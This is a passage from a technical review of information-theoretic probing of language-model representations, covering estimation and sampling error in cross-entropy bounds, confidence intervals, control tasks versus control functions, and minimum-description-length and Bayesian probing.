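d_eff = tr(H^(−1/2) G H^(−1/2))

Here H is the average curvature of the loss at the best weights, and G measures how much the gradient of the loss varies from one example to another. In a well-specified model G equals H, so d_eff is d. Otherwise d_eff depends on the true distribution, and Mourtada and Gaïffas show it can be arbitrarily large.

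They also propose a way to limit the damage for logistic regression. For each new vector, their method adds the vector to the training set with one of the two labels, refits the model, and records the predicted probability of that label. It repeats this with the other label, then rescales the two probabilities to sum to one. The resulting predictions may fall outside the linear family. The cross-entropy bound still applies, since its proof requires only that the predictions be probabilities, but refitting the model twice for each test vector takes a lot of computation.

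Regularisation is the third complication. Penalising large weights or stopping training early keeps the probe from fitting all the noise in the training data, so each parameter adds less than 1/(2n) to the estimation error. But it also keeps the probe from reaching the best weights exactly. Most real probes are regularised, and deep ones also have many sets of weights that give identical predictions, so the number of parameters is a poor predictor of their estimation error.

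Two checks give the approximate estimation error without counting parameters. The first compares test loss with training loss. If n is large and there is no regularisation, the difference is about d_eff/n, even in a misspecified model, so the estimation error is about half the difference. The second check is to retrain on half of the data. If the estimation error is c/n, halving the data doubles it, so the test loss rises by c/n, which equals the estimation error with the full data. For the Basque-sized example, the rise should be about 0.11 bits. One could subtract c/n from the full-data loss to get a better estimate of the mutual information, but that estimate would no longer be a lower bound.

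Guarantees that don't rely on these approximations are much weaker. *The Role of Mutual Information in Variational Classifiers* (Vera, Rey Vega and Piantanida, 2021) proves that, for neural classifiers whose internal representation is random, the training and true cross-entropies differ by at most order log(n)/√n with high probability. This bound shrinks far more slowly than d/n, though the paper doesn't claim it is the tightest possible.

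### Bias in the label entropy

Putting observed label frequencies into Shannon's formula gives the plug-in entropy estimate. It is also the training loss of a very simple probe, one that ignores the representation and always outputs the label frequencies it was trained on. With K labels this probe has K − 1 free parameters, because the frequencies must sum to one. Its training loss is therefore too low by about

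(K − 1)/(2n) nats

where n is now the number of labels counted. The estimate is low on average for any distribution, as Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022) prove in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*. The oldest remedy, which Miller and Madow proposed, is to add (K − 1)/(2n) back.

The bias is negligible for part-of-speech tags, at 0.00015 bits with 16 tags and 72,869 words. It is much larger when the label is the next word. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and the same number of words, the formula gives 0.49 bits, and it is no longer reliable because it assumes that n is much larger than K. *Does Dirichlet Prior Smoothing Solve the Shannon Entropy Estimation Problem?* (2015) bounds the error, with the bias contributing at most ln(1 + (K − 1)/n) nats, or 0.75 bits here. Paninski had shown that if n grows only in proportion to K, the worst-case error never goes to zero, with or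 without the Miller–Madow correction.

Underestimating the label entropy makes the cross-entropy bound too low, which is the safe direction for a lower bound. But if a researcher also estimates the conditional entropy by counting, the mutual information estimate is usually too high. Each condition has fewer counts than the full dataset, so the conditional entropy is usually underestimated by more than the label entropy is. Arora and colleagues found this in a study of the association between nouns and the adjectives that modify them. When they replaced the plug-in estimates with a better estimator, introduced by Nemenman and colleagues in 2002, the estimated mutual information fell from 20.0 to 11.4 percent of its maximum in Italian and from 20.5 to 10.5 percent in Spanish. The association remained statistically significant in five of the seven languages.

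For next-word labels, using more data is simpler than using a better estimator. Counting words requires no network or annotation, so one can estimate the label entropy from a much larger corpus, provided it has the same distribution as the test text.

### The variance of the log loss

For a fixed probe, the test loss is an average over m test examples. If they are independent, its standard error is

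(standard deviation of −log q(y|r)) / √m

In the two-valued example of the previous section, the perfect probe has a loss of 0.152 bits nine times in ten and 3.32 bits otherwise. The standard deviation is 0.95 bits, so with 1,000 test items the standard error is 0.030 bits. The overconfident probe, which gives the likelier label a probability of 0.999, has losses of 0.001 and 9.97 bits. Its standard error is 0.095 bits, three times as large, so it would need about 10,000 test items to match the perfect probe's precision.

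The misses are a tenth of the examples, but they contribute nine tenths of the variance for both probes. A much rarer mistake can matter just as much, because log loss has no upper limit. Suppose a probe gives the correct tag a probability of 10⁻³⁰ for one word in a thousand. The loss for each such word is about 100 bits, so these words add 0.1 bits to the expected cross-entropy. A test set of 1,000 words has a 37 percent chance of containing none of them. The estimated lower bound on mutual information is then about 0.1 bits too high. This error can't be detected from the test set, because the standard deviation computed from it is missing the same words.

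The estimated label entropy Ĥ(Y) also has a sampling error. In the toy corpus of nouns, verbs and adjectives, the surprise of a tag is 1 bit half the time and 2 bits otherwise, so its standard deviation is 0.5 bits. With 1,000 words, the standard error of Ĥ(Y) is 0.016 bits. If a researcher counts the labels on the test set, the errors in Ĥ(Y) and in the test loss are correlated, because a test set with many rare tags tends to raise both. In that case it is better to compute log[q(y|r)/p̂(y)] for each word, where p̂(y) is the tag's frequency, and take the standard error of the mean of these values.

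### Confidence intervals and capped losses

The usual interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the average loss being roughly normally distributed and on the test set containing enough of the rare mistakes to show how much the loss varies. For the probe with the 100-bit losses, the interval is badly wrong more than a third of the time.

No interval that is valid for every distribution can work with an unlimited loss, since an unseen mistake might always be costly enough to change the average. The solution is to cap the loss by keeping all of the probe's probabilities above some floor. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, state the resulting interval, which is a form of Hoeffding's inequality. If the loss always lies between 0 and F, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

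L(q) is within F √(ln(2/δ) / (2m)) of L̂(q)

The loss and F can be in bits or nats, as long as both use the same unit. The logarithm under the square root is natural in either case, because it comes from the probability of error. A floor of 0.01 gives F = log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. With that floor and 1,000 test items, the 95 percent confidence interval is ±0.29 bits.

The cap has to leave a proper set of probabilities. Simply raising every value below 0.01 to 0.01 does not, because with 16 tags the total could reach 1.15, and the bound could then be too high by up to 0.20 bits. A safe method is to mix the probe with a uniform guess:

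q′(y|r) = (1 − λ) q(y|r) + λ/K

The smallest possible value is λ/K. McAllester and Stratos note that a language model that ultimately backs off to a uniform distribution over characters already has such a lower limit.

With two labels, a floor of 0.01 means λ = 0.02. In the two-valued example, this lowers the perfect probe's bound by 0.0005 bits. It raises the 0.999 probe's bound from 0.002 to 0.335 bits, because the loss on each miss falls from 10 bits to 6.5. With 16 tags, however, the same floor means λ = 0.16, which adds up to 0.23 bits of loss on every word that the probe had predicted correctly with near certainty. A floor of 0.001 reduces this added loss to 0.02 bits but widens the 1,000-item interval to ±0.43 bits. The researcher should choose the floor on the development set, because choosing it on the test set would invalidate the interval.

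Hoeffding's interval is wide because it uses only the largest possible loss. It would be just as wide for a probe whose loss was almost constant. An empirical Bernstein interval, in the form that Maurer and Pontil published in 2009, also uses the variance observed in the test set, V. With 95 percent confidence on both sides together, the half-width is

√(2V ln(4/δ)/m) + 7F ln(4/δ) / (3(m − 1))

with δ = 0.05. The first term resembles a normal interval. The second allows for large losses that the test set may have missed, and it shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/m. The next table gives half-widths in bits for the perfect probe with a floor of 0.01, taking the observed variance to equal the true one.

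| Test items | Normal approximation | Empirical Bernstein | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.057 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| 25,000 | 0.011 | 0.020 | 0.057 |

With 100 items, the Bernstein interval is the widest of the three, but only slightly wider than Hoeffding's. With 25,000, about the size of the English test set of Pimentel and colleagues, it is roughly a third as wide as Hoeffding's and less than twice as wide as the normal interval. At that size, there is little reason to prefer the normal approximation if the loss is capped.

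These intervals treat the probe as fixed, which is enough for a lower bound because the inequality holds for any trained probe, and an unlucky training run can only lower the bound. The intervals cover only the cross-entropy, so a confidence limit for the mutual information also needs a lower limit for the label entropy. The permitted error has to be divided between the two limits, for example 2.5 percent each.

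Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, construct this kind of lower bound on entropy. They need an entropy that is certainly not too high because they use it to show how much error is unavoidable when an attacker tries to reconstruct training images from a model. Their estimate is a plug-in estimate for images with added noise, so it is low on average and they don't need to allow for its bias. For the sampling error they use McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far an estimate can be from its average when no single example can change it much. The same reasoning applies to counted tags.

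### Words from the same sentence

These formulas all assume that test examples are independent, but words from the same sentence may not be. If a sentence is in an unusual style or the annotator misread it, the probe may do badly on many of its words. Suppose every sentence has 20 words and the losses on any two words in the same sentence have a correlation of 0.05. The variance of the average loss is then 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times what the formula for independent words gives, so the standard error is about 40 percent larger.

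The usual remedy is to resample whole sentences, which keeps the dependence between their words intact. From a test set of 1,250 sentences, one draws 1,250 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. One recomputes the test loss and the label entropy on this new set, and repeats the procedure a thousand times or more. The middle 95 percent of the results form the confidence interval. If the sentences come from a few long documents, drawing whole documents is safer.

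Resampling can't produce a mistake that never occurred in the test set, so it shares the main weakness of the normal approximation. To get a guaranteed interval, one can treat each sentence's average loss as a single observation. For 1,250 sentences of 20 words, Hoeffding's interval with a floor of 0.01 is ±0.26 bits, compared with ±0.06 if all 25,000 words were independent. The true uncertainty is probably much closer to ±0.06, but proving that requires an assumption about how the words depend on each other.

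Dependence between words also increases the estimation error from training. If 72,869 training words contain only as much evidence as 40,000 independent words would, the error is correspondingly larger than d/(2n).

### Choosing a probe on the test set

Suppose a researcher trains 50 equally good probes, tests all of them on the same 1,000 items, and reports the best result. If each test loss had an independent standard error of 0.030 bits, the lowest of the 50 would be about 0.07 bits below the true value on average. In practice the errors are correlated, because the same items are hard for every probe, so the bias is smaller, but it still makes the bound too high. Pimentel and colleagues avoided this problem by using validation data to choose among their 50 probes.

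A researcher who wants to choose among 50 probes on the test set can use wider intervals. All 50 intervals hold simultaneously with 95 percent confidence if each fails at most 0.1 percent of the time, so the chosen probe's interval holds too, however the researcher chose it. The term ln(2/δ) in Hoeffding's interval becomes ln(2 × 50/δ), which widens the interval for 1,000 items and a floor of 0.01 from ±0.29 to ±0.41 bits. The width grows slowly as probes are added because it depends on their number only through the logarithm.

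Bourne and Allison use this method for their entropy limits. They fix a grid of settings in advance, make the limits hold for the whole grid, and then pick the setting that gives the strongest result. The grid must be fixed in advance because the correction doesn't cover someone who redesigns the probe after seeing the test results and then tests again. The number of probes they might have tried is unknown.

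### Comparing two representations

Researchers often want to know which of two layers or networks carries more information about a label. Each cross-entropy bound falls below the true mutual information by some gap. Because the two gaps don't cancel, the difference between the bounds is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true difference. If the two representations have bounds B₁ and B₂ and gaps g₁ and g₂, Pimentel and colleagues show that the true difference is at most B₁ − B₂ + g₁ and at least B₁ − B₂ − g₂. Neither limit can be computed, because each contains an unknown gap.

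Estimation error alone can make one representation appear more informative than another. Suppose two representations carry exactly the same information about 16 tags, one in 768 coordinates and the other in 300, and that linear probes are well-specified for both. With 72,869 training words, the expected estimation errors are 0.114 and 0.045 bits. The smaller representation therefore appears to carry 0.07 bits more, only because its probe has fewer weights to learn. A larger test set would give a more precise estimate of this false difference but would not reduce it. Effects like this explain how Pimentel and colleagues could measure less information in BERT's vectors than in a simpler representation computable from them, even though the vectors must carry at least as much.

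Statistical tests for such comparisons should be paired, meaning that they average the difference between the two probes' losses on each test item. In the two-valued example, the underconfident probe, which gives the more likely label a probability of 0.8, has an expected loss 0.053 bits higher than the perfect probe's. If each probe has its own test set of 1,000 items, the standard error of the difference is 0.036 bits, so the result could easily be due to chance. If both use the same 1,000 items, most of the variation cancels, because both have high losses on the items with the less likely label. The standard error falls to 0.011 bits, and the difference is nearly five standard errors from zero.

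Both of these probes use the same representation, so the true difference in information is zero. The paired test is still correct, because it compares the probes' expected losses, which do differ. It can show that one trained probe predicts the labels of new examples better than another. Testing whether a type of probe does better on one representation than on another requires several training runs on different samples of the training data. Even then, the result only concerns what that type of probe can extract from that much data. To show that one representation carries more information than another, a researcher would need a lower bound for the first that exceeds an upper bound for the second.

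### Dividing examples between training and testing

When the number of labelled examples is fixed, moving examples from the test set to the training set reduces the estimation error but increases the test-sampling error. Li, Baptista and Marzouk (2024), in *Expected information gain estimation via density approximations*, appear to have been the first to analyse this trade-off for mutual information. They work on the design of experiments, where each example may require a computationally intensive simulation. They use N training examples to fit one model to the conditional distribution and another to the marginal distribution, then average the log ratio of the two models' densities over M other examples.

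If the models have a fixed number of parameters and include the true distributions, the bias shrinks as 1/N, in line with d/(2n), and the mean squared error is of order 1/M + 1/N². The training set size that minimizes this error then grows only as T^(2/3), where T = N + M is the total number of training and evaluation examples, so the share of examples that should go to evaluation increases with T.

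That analysis describes only the limit of large samples. Li (2026), in *Mutual Information Estimation via Triangular Transport Maps*, proves results for finite samples. For fixed fitted models, the expected error of the estimate is exactly

(KL divergence of the marginal model) − (average KL divergence of the conditional model)

If the label entropy is known, no marginal model is needed, so the first term is zero and only the gap of the ordinary cross-entropy bound remains. The error can be positive or negative when both models are fitted. McAllester and Stratos estimated mutual information as such a difference of two cross-entropies on randomly shuffled pairs, where the true value is zero, and got −2.38 bits for news articles and −2.64 bits for translations.

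Li then proves that, with high probability, the total error is at most a sampling term proportional to 1/√M plus the two divergences. For smooth densities, the conditional divergence shrinks at least as fast as N^(−a), up to a constant, where

a = 2α/(2α + D)

Here α measures the density's smoothness, roughly the number of derivatives it has, and D is the total number of coordinates of both variables. The training set that minimises Li's error bound grows as T^(2/(2a+1)). In the experiments, both variables have one coordinate and α = 2, so a = 2/3 and the exponent is 6/7. Li compared this rule with a smaller training set growing as T^(3/4), which in theory is enough for the same rate of convergence. With 2,000 examples in total, both rules used 1,000 for training. With a million, the first used about 206,000 and the second about 106,000, and the first had the smaller error.

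These theorems are hard to apply to probes. They concern a continuous Y with a smooth density, but tags are discrete. They also require α > D/2, so for a representation with 768 coordinates, the density would need more than 384 derivatives, which nobody can check for a language model's activations.

The parametric argument does carry over, but it implies a very different split at realistic sizes. Suppose the linear probe with 11,535 free parameters has a log loss with a standard deviation of 1 bit, and that d/(2N) holds. With 100,000 labelled words, the mean squared error is lowest when about 97,000 go to training and fewer than 3,000 to testing. The best split reaches half and half only at about 280 million words. The rule that most examples should go to evaluation is true in the limit, but 100,000 words is far too few for it to apply to a probe of this size. For a probe with two parameters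 and 2,000 examples, the best split uses only about 235 examples for training.

Mean squared error also penalises overestimates and underestimates equally. A researcher who wants the highest *guaranteed* lower bound should instead minimise the estimation error plus the width of the confidence interval. For the same probe and 100,000 independent words, with a one-sided 95 percent Hoeffding limit and a floor of 0.001, the best split is about 75,000 words for training and 25,000 for testing. The estimation error is then 0.11 bits and the allowance for test sampling is 0.08 bits, so the guaranteed bound is expected to be about 0.19 bits below what the best linear probe could give with unlimited data. The loss from the floor and the allowance for the label entropy must also be subtracted.

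### What a study should report

- The test cross-entropy and the label entropy as separate numbers, with their unit, the data behind each and the method used to estimate the entropy.
- The number of training, development and test examples, in sentences or documents as well as words.
- The number of free parameters, the regularisation, and the test loss after training on half the data.
- How many probes were tried and which data decided between them.
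- The probability floor, if there is one, and how the probe's outputs were changed to enforce it.
- A confidence interval, its type and the unit of resampling.
- For comparisons, the paired difference in loss with its own interval, described as a difference between probes unless an upper bound on the weaker representation's information is available.

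## The case for using the best available probe

Many researchers prefer simple probes, usually linear ones. They reason that a simple probe can only find structure the network has already built, whereas a complex one might learn the task by itself. Pimentel and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from three premises:

1. Probing aims to estimate the mutual information I(Y;R).
2. Every probe gives a lower bound on I(Y;R).
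3. The highest of several lower bounds is the closest to the true value.

A researcher should therefore choose the probe with the lowest expected cross-entropy, however large or complicated it is. The second premise is a theorem and the third is arithmetic, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to dispute the premise about the purpose of probing.

### What "best" means

Pimentel and colleagues argue for using the best available probe under the heading "Bigger Probes are Better", but their argument doesn't depend on the probe's size. The best probe is the one with the lowest loss on held-out data, in practice the development set. Accuracy is the wrong criterion because equally accurate probes can give very different bounds.

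The number of parameters is also the wrong criterion, because larger probes need more training data. A linear probe for 16 tags on 768 coordinates has 11,535 free parameters, and a probe with one hidden layer of 50 units has about 39,000. Suppose the hidden layer lowers the approximation error by 0.05 bits. If each free parameter raises the expected cross-entropy by roughly 1/(2n) nats, where n is the number of training words, the extra parameters outweigh that improvement unless the training set has at least 400,000 words. With the 72,869 Basque training words, the larger probe would give the worse bound, even though it can represent every linear probe. Regularisation makes the increase hard to predict, so it's better to choose the probe using the development set.

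### Improving a probe after training

An overconfident probe can give a poor bound even if it ranks the labels perfectly. Temperature scaling often fixes this by dividing all the probe's scores by a constant T before the softmax, which leaves their order, and so the accuracy, unchanged. In the two-valued example, the overconfident probe gives the more likely label a probability of 0.999 when the true figure is 0.9. Its two scores differ by ln 999 = 6.91. Dividing by T = 3.14 reduces the difference to 2.20, which is ln 9, so the probability becomes 0.9. The bound rises from 0.002 bits to 0.531 bits, the full mutual information.

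*Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) describes a general way to split a classifier's loss into calibration error, which the best possible post-processing would remove, and refinement error, which would remain. The 0.999 probe's loss of 0.998 bits consists of 0.529 bits of calibration error and 0.469 bits of refinement error. For cross-entropy, the refinement error is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the probe's output is known. Perfect recalibration therefore raises the bound to the mutual information between the label and the probe's output, which can't exceed I(Y;R).

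Temperature scaling applies the same correction to every prediction, so it may remove only part of the calibration error. But it fits only one constant, and with 1,000 development examples, the error in estimating that constant adds less than 0.001 bits to the expected cross-entropy.

Another option is to average the probabilities of several probes. Suppose one probe gives the correct tag a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. Their losses are 0.15 and 3.32 bits, which average 1.74. The averaged probability is 0.5, which has a loss of 1 bit. Because −log is convex, the loss of the averaged probability is never higher than the probes' average loss on any example. The averaged probabilities still sum to one across tags, so the bound still applies.

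An ensemble of probes can do worse than its best member if the others are much weaker. Weighting the probes by their performance on the development set usually avoids this. A researcher who has already trained 50 probes to find the best one can therefore often get a higher bound by combining them, with almost no extra computation. Averaging tends to make the predictions less confident, so recalibrating afterwards makes sense.

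### The objection from memorisation

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a successful probe shows that a representation encodes linguistic structure, or only that the probe has learned the task. To find out, they invented control tasks, in which each distinct word in the vocabulary gets a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. If *dog* gets the adverb tag, it is tagged as an adverb in every sentence. These tags follow no rule of English, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the control tags.

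They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, using an English corpus with 45 part-of-speech tags.

| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe scores 0.1 points higher than the linear one on the real tags and 21.6 points higher on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang suggest that its advantage on the real tags may come from its greater capacity, and they recommend choosing probes that are both accurate and selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to restrain large probes, but it didn't reliably make them more selective.

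Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that because the first layer is closer to the input, the probe can more easily identify the word and use it to predict the tag.

### The reply, and what it leaves open

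Pimentel and colleagues call the choice between the vector encoding the structure and the probe learning the task a false dichotomy. The probe's only input is the vector, so if the probe predicts the tags of new examples better than the tag frequencies alone would, the vector must carry information about the tags, however much the probe had to learn to use it. Memorising the quirks of the training set can't raise the bound, because it lowers the training loss without lowering the held-out loss.

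They also see no reason to penalise probes for memorising. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, which returns the tag that a word had in the training data and guesses the most common tag for new words. Preferring selective probes therefore means preferring probes that are bad at lookup, although people learn much of a language by memorising words.

The argument is right about the bound, but memorisation in a control task does generalise to held-out data, because the same words recur in new sentences. The 92.8 percent in the table is a score on sentences the probe wasn't trained on. If the vector determines the word, it also determines the control tag. The mutual information between vector and control tag, once the random tags are fixed, therefore equals the label entropy, which is its maximum.

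A probe for real tags could work the same way, by identifying the word from the vector and looking up its usual tag in a table learned from the training labels. The bound would be correct, since the vector does carry that information. But the probe would have learned which words are nouns from the annotators, not from the network. An ordinary held-out loss doesn't show whether this happened or the network grouped the nouns together itself.

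If the researcher puts all occurrences of each word in the same set, either training or test, a lookup table learned in training is useless on the test words. Accuracy on control tags should then fall to chance. A probe for real tags can identify the test nouns only if their vectors resemble those of the training nouns in some way. The resulting bound applies to the words in the test set, which may not be typical of the language.

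Control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts a language model instead of training a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48 percent on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags. This would have made it the least selective method in the study, which contradicted the study's other evidence. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on a control task can come only from the probe.

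That assumption is still common. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, says that random labels break any relationship between the activations and the property, and treats high selectivity as evidence that the representation encodes the property. But labels drawn at random for each word are still related to the activations, because the activations determine the word and the word determines its label.

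Controls are more informative when they target a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into the model recovers the answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves the effect of position and removes everything else. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, so position alone can't explain their success. Their average advantage in area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was about 0.28 with a Llama model and 0.26 with a Qwen model.

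### How much a probe can memorise

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as State Transition*, derive a limit on memorisation from the size of the probe. Suppose the training labels are N independent fair coin flips that nothing in the network helps to predict, and the probe's trained weights can store at most P bits. Its predictions then carry at most P bits of information about the labels. Fano's inequality turns this into a limit on accuracy:

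expected training accuracy ≤ ½ + √((ln 2 / 2) · P/N)

The proof is sound, but the limit is loose. A linear probe for two labels on 768 coordinates has 768 weights and one constant. At 16 bits each, P is 12,304 bits. The limit is 96 percent with 20,000 training labels and 65 percent with 200,000. If P is more than about 0.72 bits per training label, the limit exceeds 100 percent and rules out nothing.

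The result also applies only to *training* accuracy. A held-out score doesn't need this protection, because every probe is right half the time on average on new coin flips. The result doesn't settle the dispute over control tasks either. Control tasks draw one random label per distinct word rather than one per occurrence, so a probe that can memorize a label for each word in the vocabulary can fit a corpus many times larger than the vocabulary.

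As a check, Zhang and colleagues also probed a randomly initialised network. Their probes included a small trainable change to the network's input embeddings. On the hardest true-or-false logic puzzles, accuracy was 52.2 percent with the random network and 60.25 percent with the pretrained one, where guessing gives 50. They conclude that the random network does about as well as guessing. However, on the easiest multiple-choice deduction problems, accuracy with the random network was 57.24 percent, where guessing gives 25, so even an untrained network can pass on a lot of usable information about its input.

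### Are control tasks and control functions equivalent?

Pimentel and colleagues proposed a different baseline, called a control function. It keeps the real labels but replaces the representation, for example by swapping each contextual vector for a fixed vector that depends only on the word. The gain is the cross-entropy with the replacement minus the cross-entropy with the original representation.

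Zhu and Rudzicz argue that this amounts to the same thing as a control task, if one measures both in cross-entropy. They start from the identity

expected cross-entropy = H(Y) − I(Y;R) + gap

A low loss can therefore reflect either an informative representation or a small gap, which means that the probe has learned the task well. They conclude that Hewitt and Liang's dichotomy is valid. The dichotomy fairly explains why one loss is lower than another, but a small gap can't explain a positive bound by itself, because if I(Y;R) were zero, the expected cross-entropy would be at least H(Y) for every probe.

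Now write C for the control label, and subtract the real task's cross-entropy from the control task's:

difference = [H(C) − H(Y)] + [I(Y;R) − I(C;R)] + [gap for C − gap for Y]

Zhu and Rudzicz assume that the control labels are independent of the representation, so I(C;R) is zero. If the two label entropies are also equal, the difference is I(Y;R) plus the difference between the gaps. The error in the gain has the same form, so they conclude that the two criteria are equivalent up to constants.

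Independence fails for Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, because the vector determines the word and the word determines C. I(C;R) then equals H(C), and the difference becomes

gap for C − H(Y|R) − gap for Y

This is no longer an estimate of I(Y;R). The change only adds a constant for probes on the same representation, so their ranking stays the same. But with or without independence, a probe can improve its ranking by doing worse on the control task. Suppose probe A has a gap of 0.05 bits on the real task and 0.2 bits on the control task, while probe B has gaps of 0.1 and 1. B scores 0.75 bits higher on the difference, although its bound on the mutual information is 0.05 bits lower.

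Zhu and Rudzicz tested the claimed agreement on multilingual BERT, using part-of-speech tags in English, French and Spanish. They trained probes with more than 10,000 combinations of settings and averaged each combination's results over four random seeds. They measured how similarly the criteria ranked the probes using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

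| Language | Selectivity and gain | Control task: accuracy and cross-entropy versions | Control function: accuracy and cross-entropy versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| French | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Spanish | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

They describe the agreement between selectivity and gain as high because it is similar to the agreement between accuracy and cross-entropy, which they regard as a strong baseline. But all nine correlations are close to zero, which more naturally suggests that selectivity and gain rank probes quite differently, and that switching from accuracy to cross-entropy changes the ranking just as much. A researcher who wants the tightest bound can't rely on either form of control to find it and should select on cross-entropy itself.

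### Counting the cost of learning

A more basic objection is that a perfect probe may reveal nothing about the network. Pimentel and colleagues assumed that BERT gives every word in every sentence a unique vector, and Nikolaou and colleagues have since proved a similar property for left-to-right language models. A representation that loses nothing carries exactly as much information about the tags as the text does, even if the network is untrained. Trained and untrained networks differ in how hard that information is to extract. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes this problem for a GPT-2-style model, whose hidden states determine a single correct text that is difficult to compute efficiently. Pimentel and colleagues concede that with perfect probes one learns about language and not about the representations, and they recommend that future work pursue "ease of extraction".

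Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this ease by the length of a message. Alice has the vectors and their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a trained probe, each label takes −log₂ q(y|r) bits, which is the probe's loss on that label. But Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so learning one adds to the length of the message.

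Their online code does this without sending any weights. Alice sends the first block of labels with a uniform code. She and Bob then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to encode the next one. They repeat this, retraining on everything sent so far, until Bob has all the labels. The table shows an invented example with 1,000 labels and four equally common tags.

| Block | Labels used for training | Representation A: loss per label | Representation A: bits sent | Representation B: loss per label | Representation B: bits sent |
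|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 0 | 2.0 | 200 | 2.0 | 200 |
| Next 100 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.8 | 180 |
| Next 200 | 200 | 0.7 | 140 | 1.3 | 260 |
| Last 600 | 400 | 0.5 | 300 | 0.5 | 300 |
| Total | | | 740 | | 940 |

An ordinary test after training on 400 labels would give both representations a bound of 1.5 bits. The online code is 200 bits shorter for A because a probe needs fewer examples to learn from A. The probe encodes each block before training on its labels, so for independent examples the expected code length per label is at least H(Y|R). Subtracting the code length per label from the label entropy gives another lower bound on the mutual information, 1.26 bits for A and 1.06 for B. This bound is looser because it includes the losses of the early, poorly trained probes.

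Voita and Titov applied the code to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. On ELMo's input layer, whose vectors don't depend on context, the probe was more accurate on control tags (96.3 percent) than on real ones (93.7 percent), but the code for the control tags was much longer, at 302 kilobits against 173. On the first contextual layer, the code was 515 kilobits long for the control tags and 96 for the real ones, or more than 0.5 and about 0.1 bits per word. Of ten probe designs tested on the input layer, eight were more accurate on the control task, but the real tags had the shorter code with all ten.

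A second code, the variational code, directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and removes units that save fewer bits than they add. On the first contextual layer, the probe for real tags kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers, while the probe for control tags kept 272 and 260. The results from both codes therefore indicate that the real tags follow a simpler pattern in the vectors. Mutual information can't be used to detect this difference, because the vectors' mutual information with the control tags is already as high as it can be.

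Code length has its own drawback, since it depends on the size of the dataset. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) point out that the total grows without limit as more labels are added. Its surplus over the labels' true entropy also grows without limit, because each new label adds a little more estimation error. They propose instead measuring how much information is available to someone who has seen a fixed set of N examples.

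Their Bayesian agent has a prior over the parameters of two models, one that predicts the label alone and one that predicts it from the representation. After N examples, its Bayesian mutual information is

(cross-entropy of the label model) − (cross-entropy of the model that sees R)

with both averages taken over the true distribution. Before any data, a neutral prior makes the two predictions the same, so the value is zero. With unlimited data and under standard conditions, it tends to I(Y;R) if the models include the true distribution, and otherwise to the best score that the model family allows.

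In between, Bayesian mutual information can be negative, unlike ordinary mutual information, because a misleading model can predict worse with the representation than without it. Suppose two fair coins are independent, but an agent believes that they match two times in three. The true mutual information is zero, and the agent's Bayesian mutual information is −0.085 bits. Also unlike ordinary mutual information, it can increase when the input is processed. A sentence and its vectors may carry the same information, but an agent with a thousand examples may predict far better from the vectors. This answers the objection about lossless representations, because a trained network's representation can have a higher value than the network's input.

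Pimentel and Cotterell plotted this quantity for 50 training sizes, from a single example to a whole corpus, in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish. In English part-of-speech tagging, random word vectors slowly approached the score of fastText, a set of trained word vectors. Both kinds of vector identify the word, so their true mutual information with the tag is the same, but a probe needs more data to learn from the random ones. ALBERT, a relative of BERT, made the English tags easiest to extract. In labeling English grammatical relations with very little data, BERT and its relatives had negative scores, probably because the probe overfitted their high-dimensional vectors, while fastText's scores stayed positive.

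Pimentel and Cotterell's Bayesian theory averages over all plausible neural networks. This is intractable, so their experiment used the single most probable set of weights, which is an ordinary probe with a penalty on large weights. Apart from some smoothing of the label frequencies, their curves show how the cross-entropy bound changes with the amount of training data, and other researchers can draw the same curves without adopting the theory. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* takes the Bayesian approach further and argues that probing should measure how much a representation biases a learner towards good solutions to a task.

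### Which questions the argument settles

The best-probe argument holds when the question is whether a representation carries at least a certain amount of information about a label. For example, someone who wants to know whether a network's activations could leak a user's location has no reason to stop at a linear probe. Allowing for sampling error, any probe that predicts the location of new users gives a lower bound, and a better probe gives a higher one.

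The argument fails when the question is whether the network *uses* the information. Hewitt and Liang made up their control tags after ELMo had been trained, so ELMo can't be using them, yet a probe recovers them 92.8 percent of the time. To find out whether a network uses a property, a researcher has to change the activations that carry it and see whether the network's behaviour changes.

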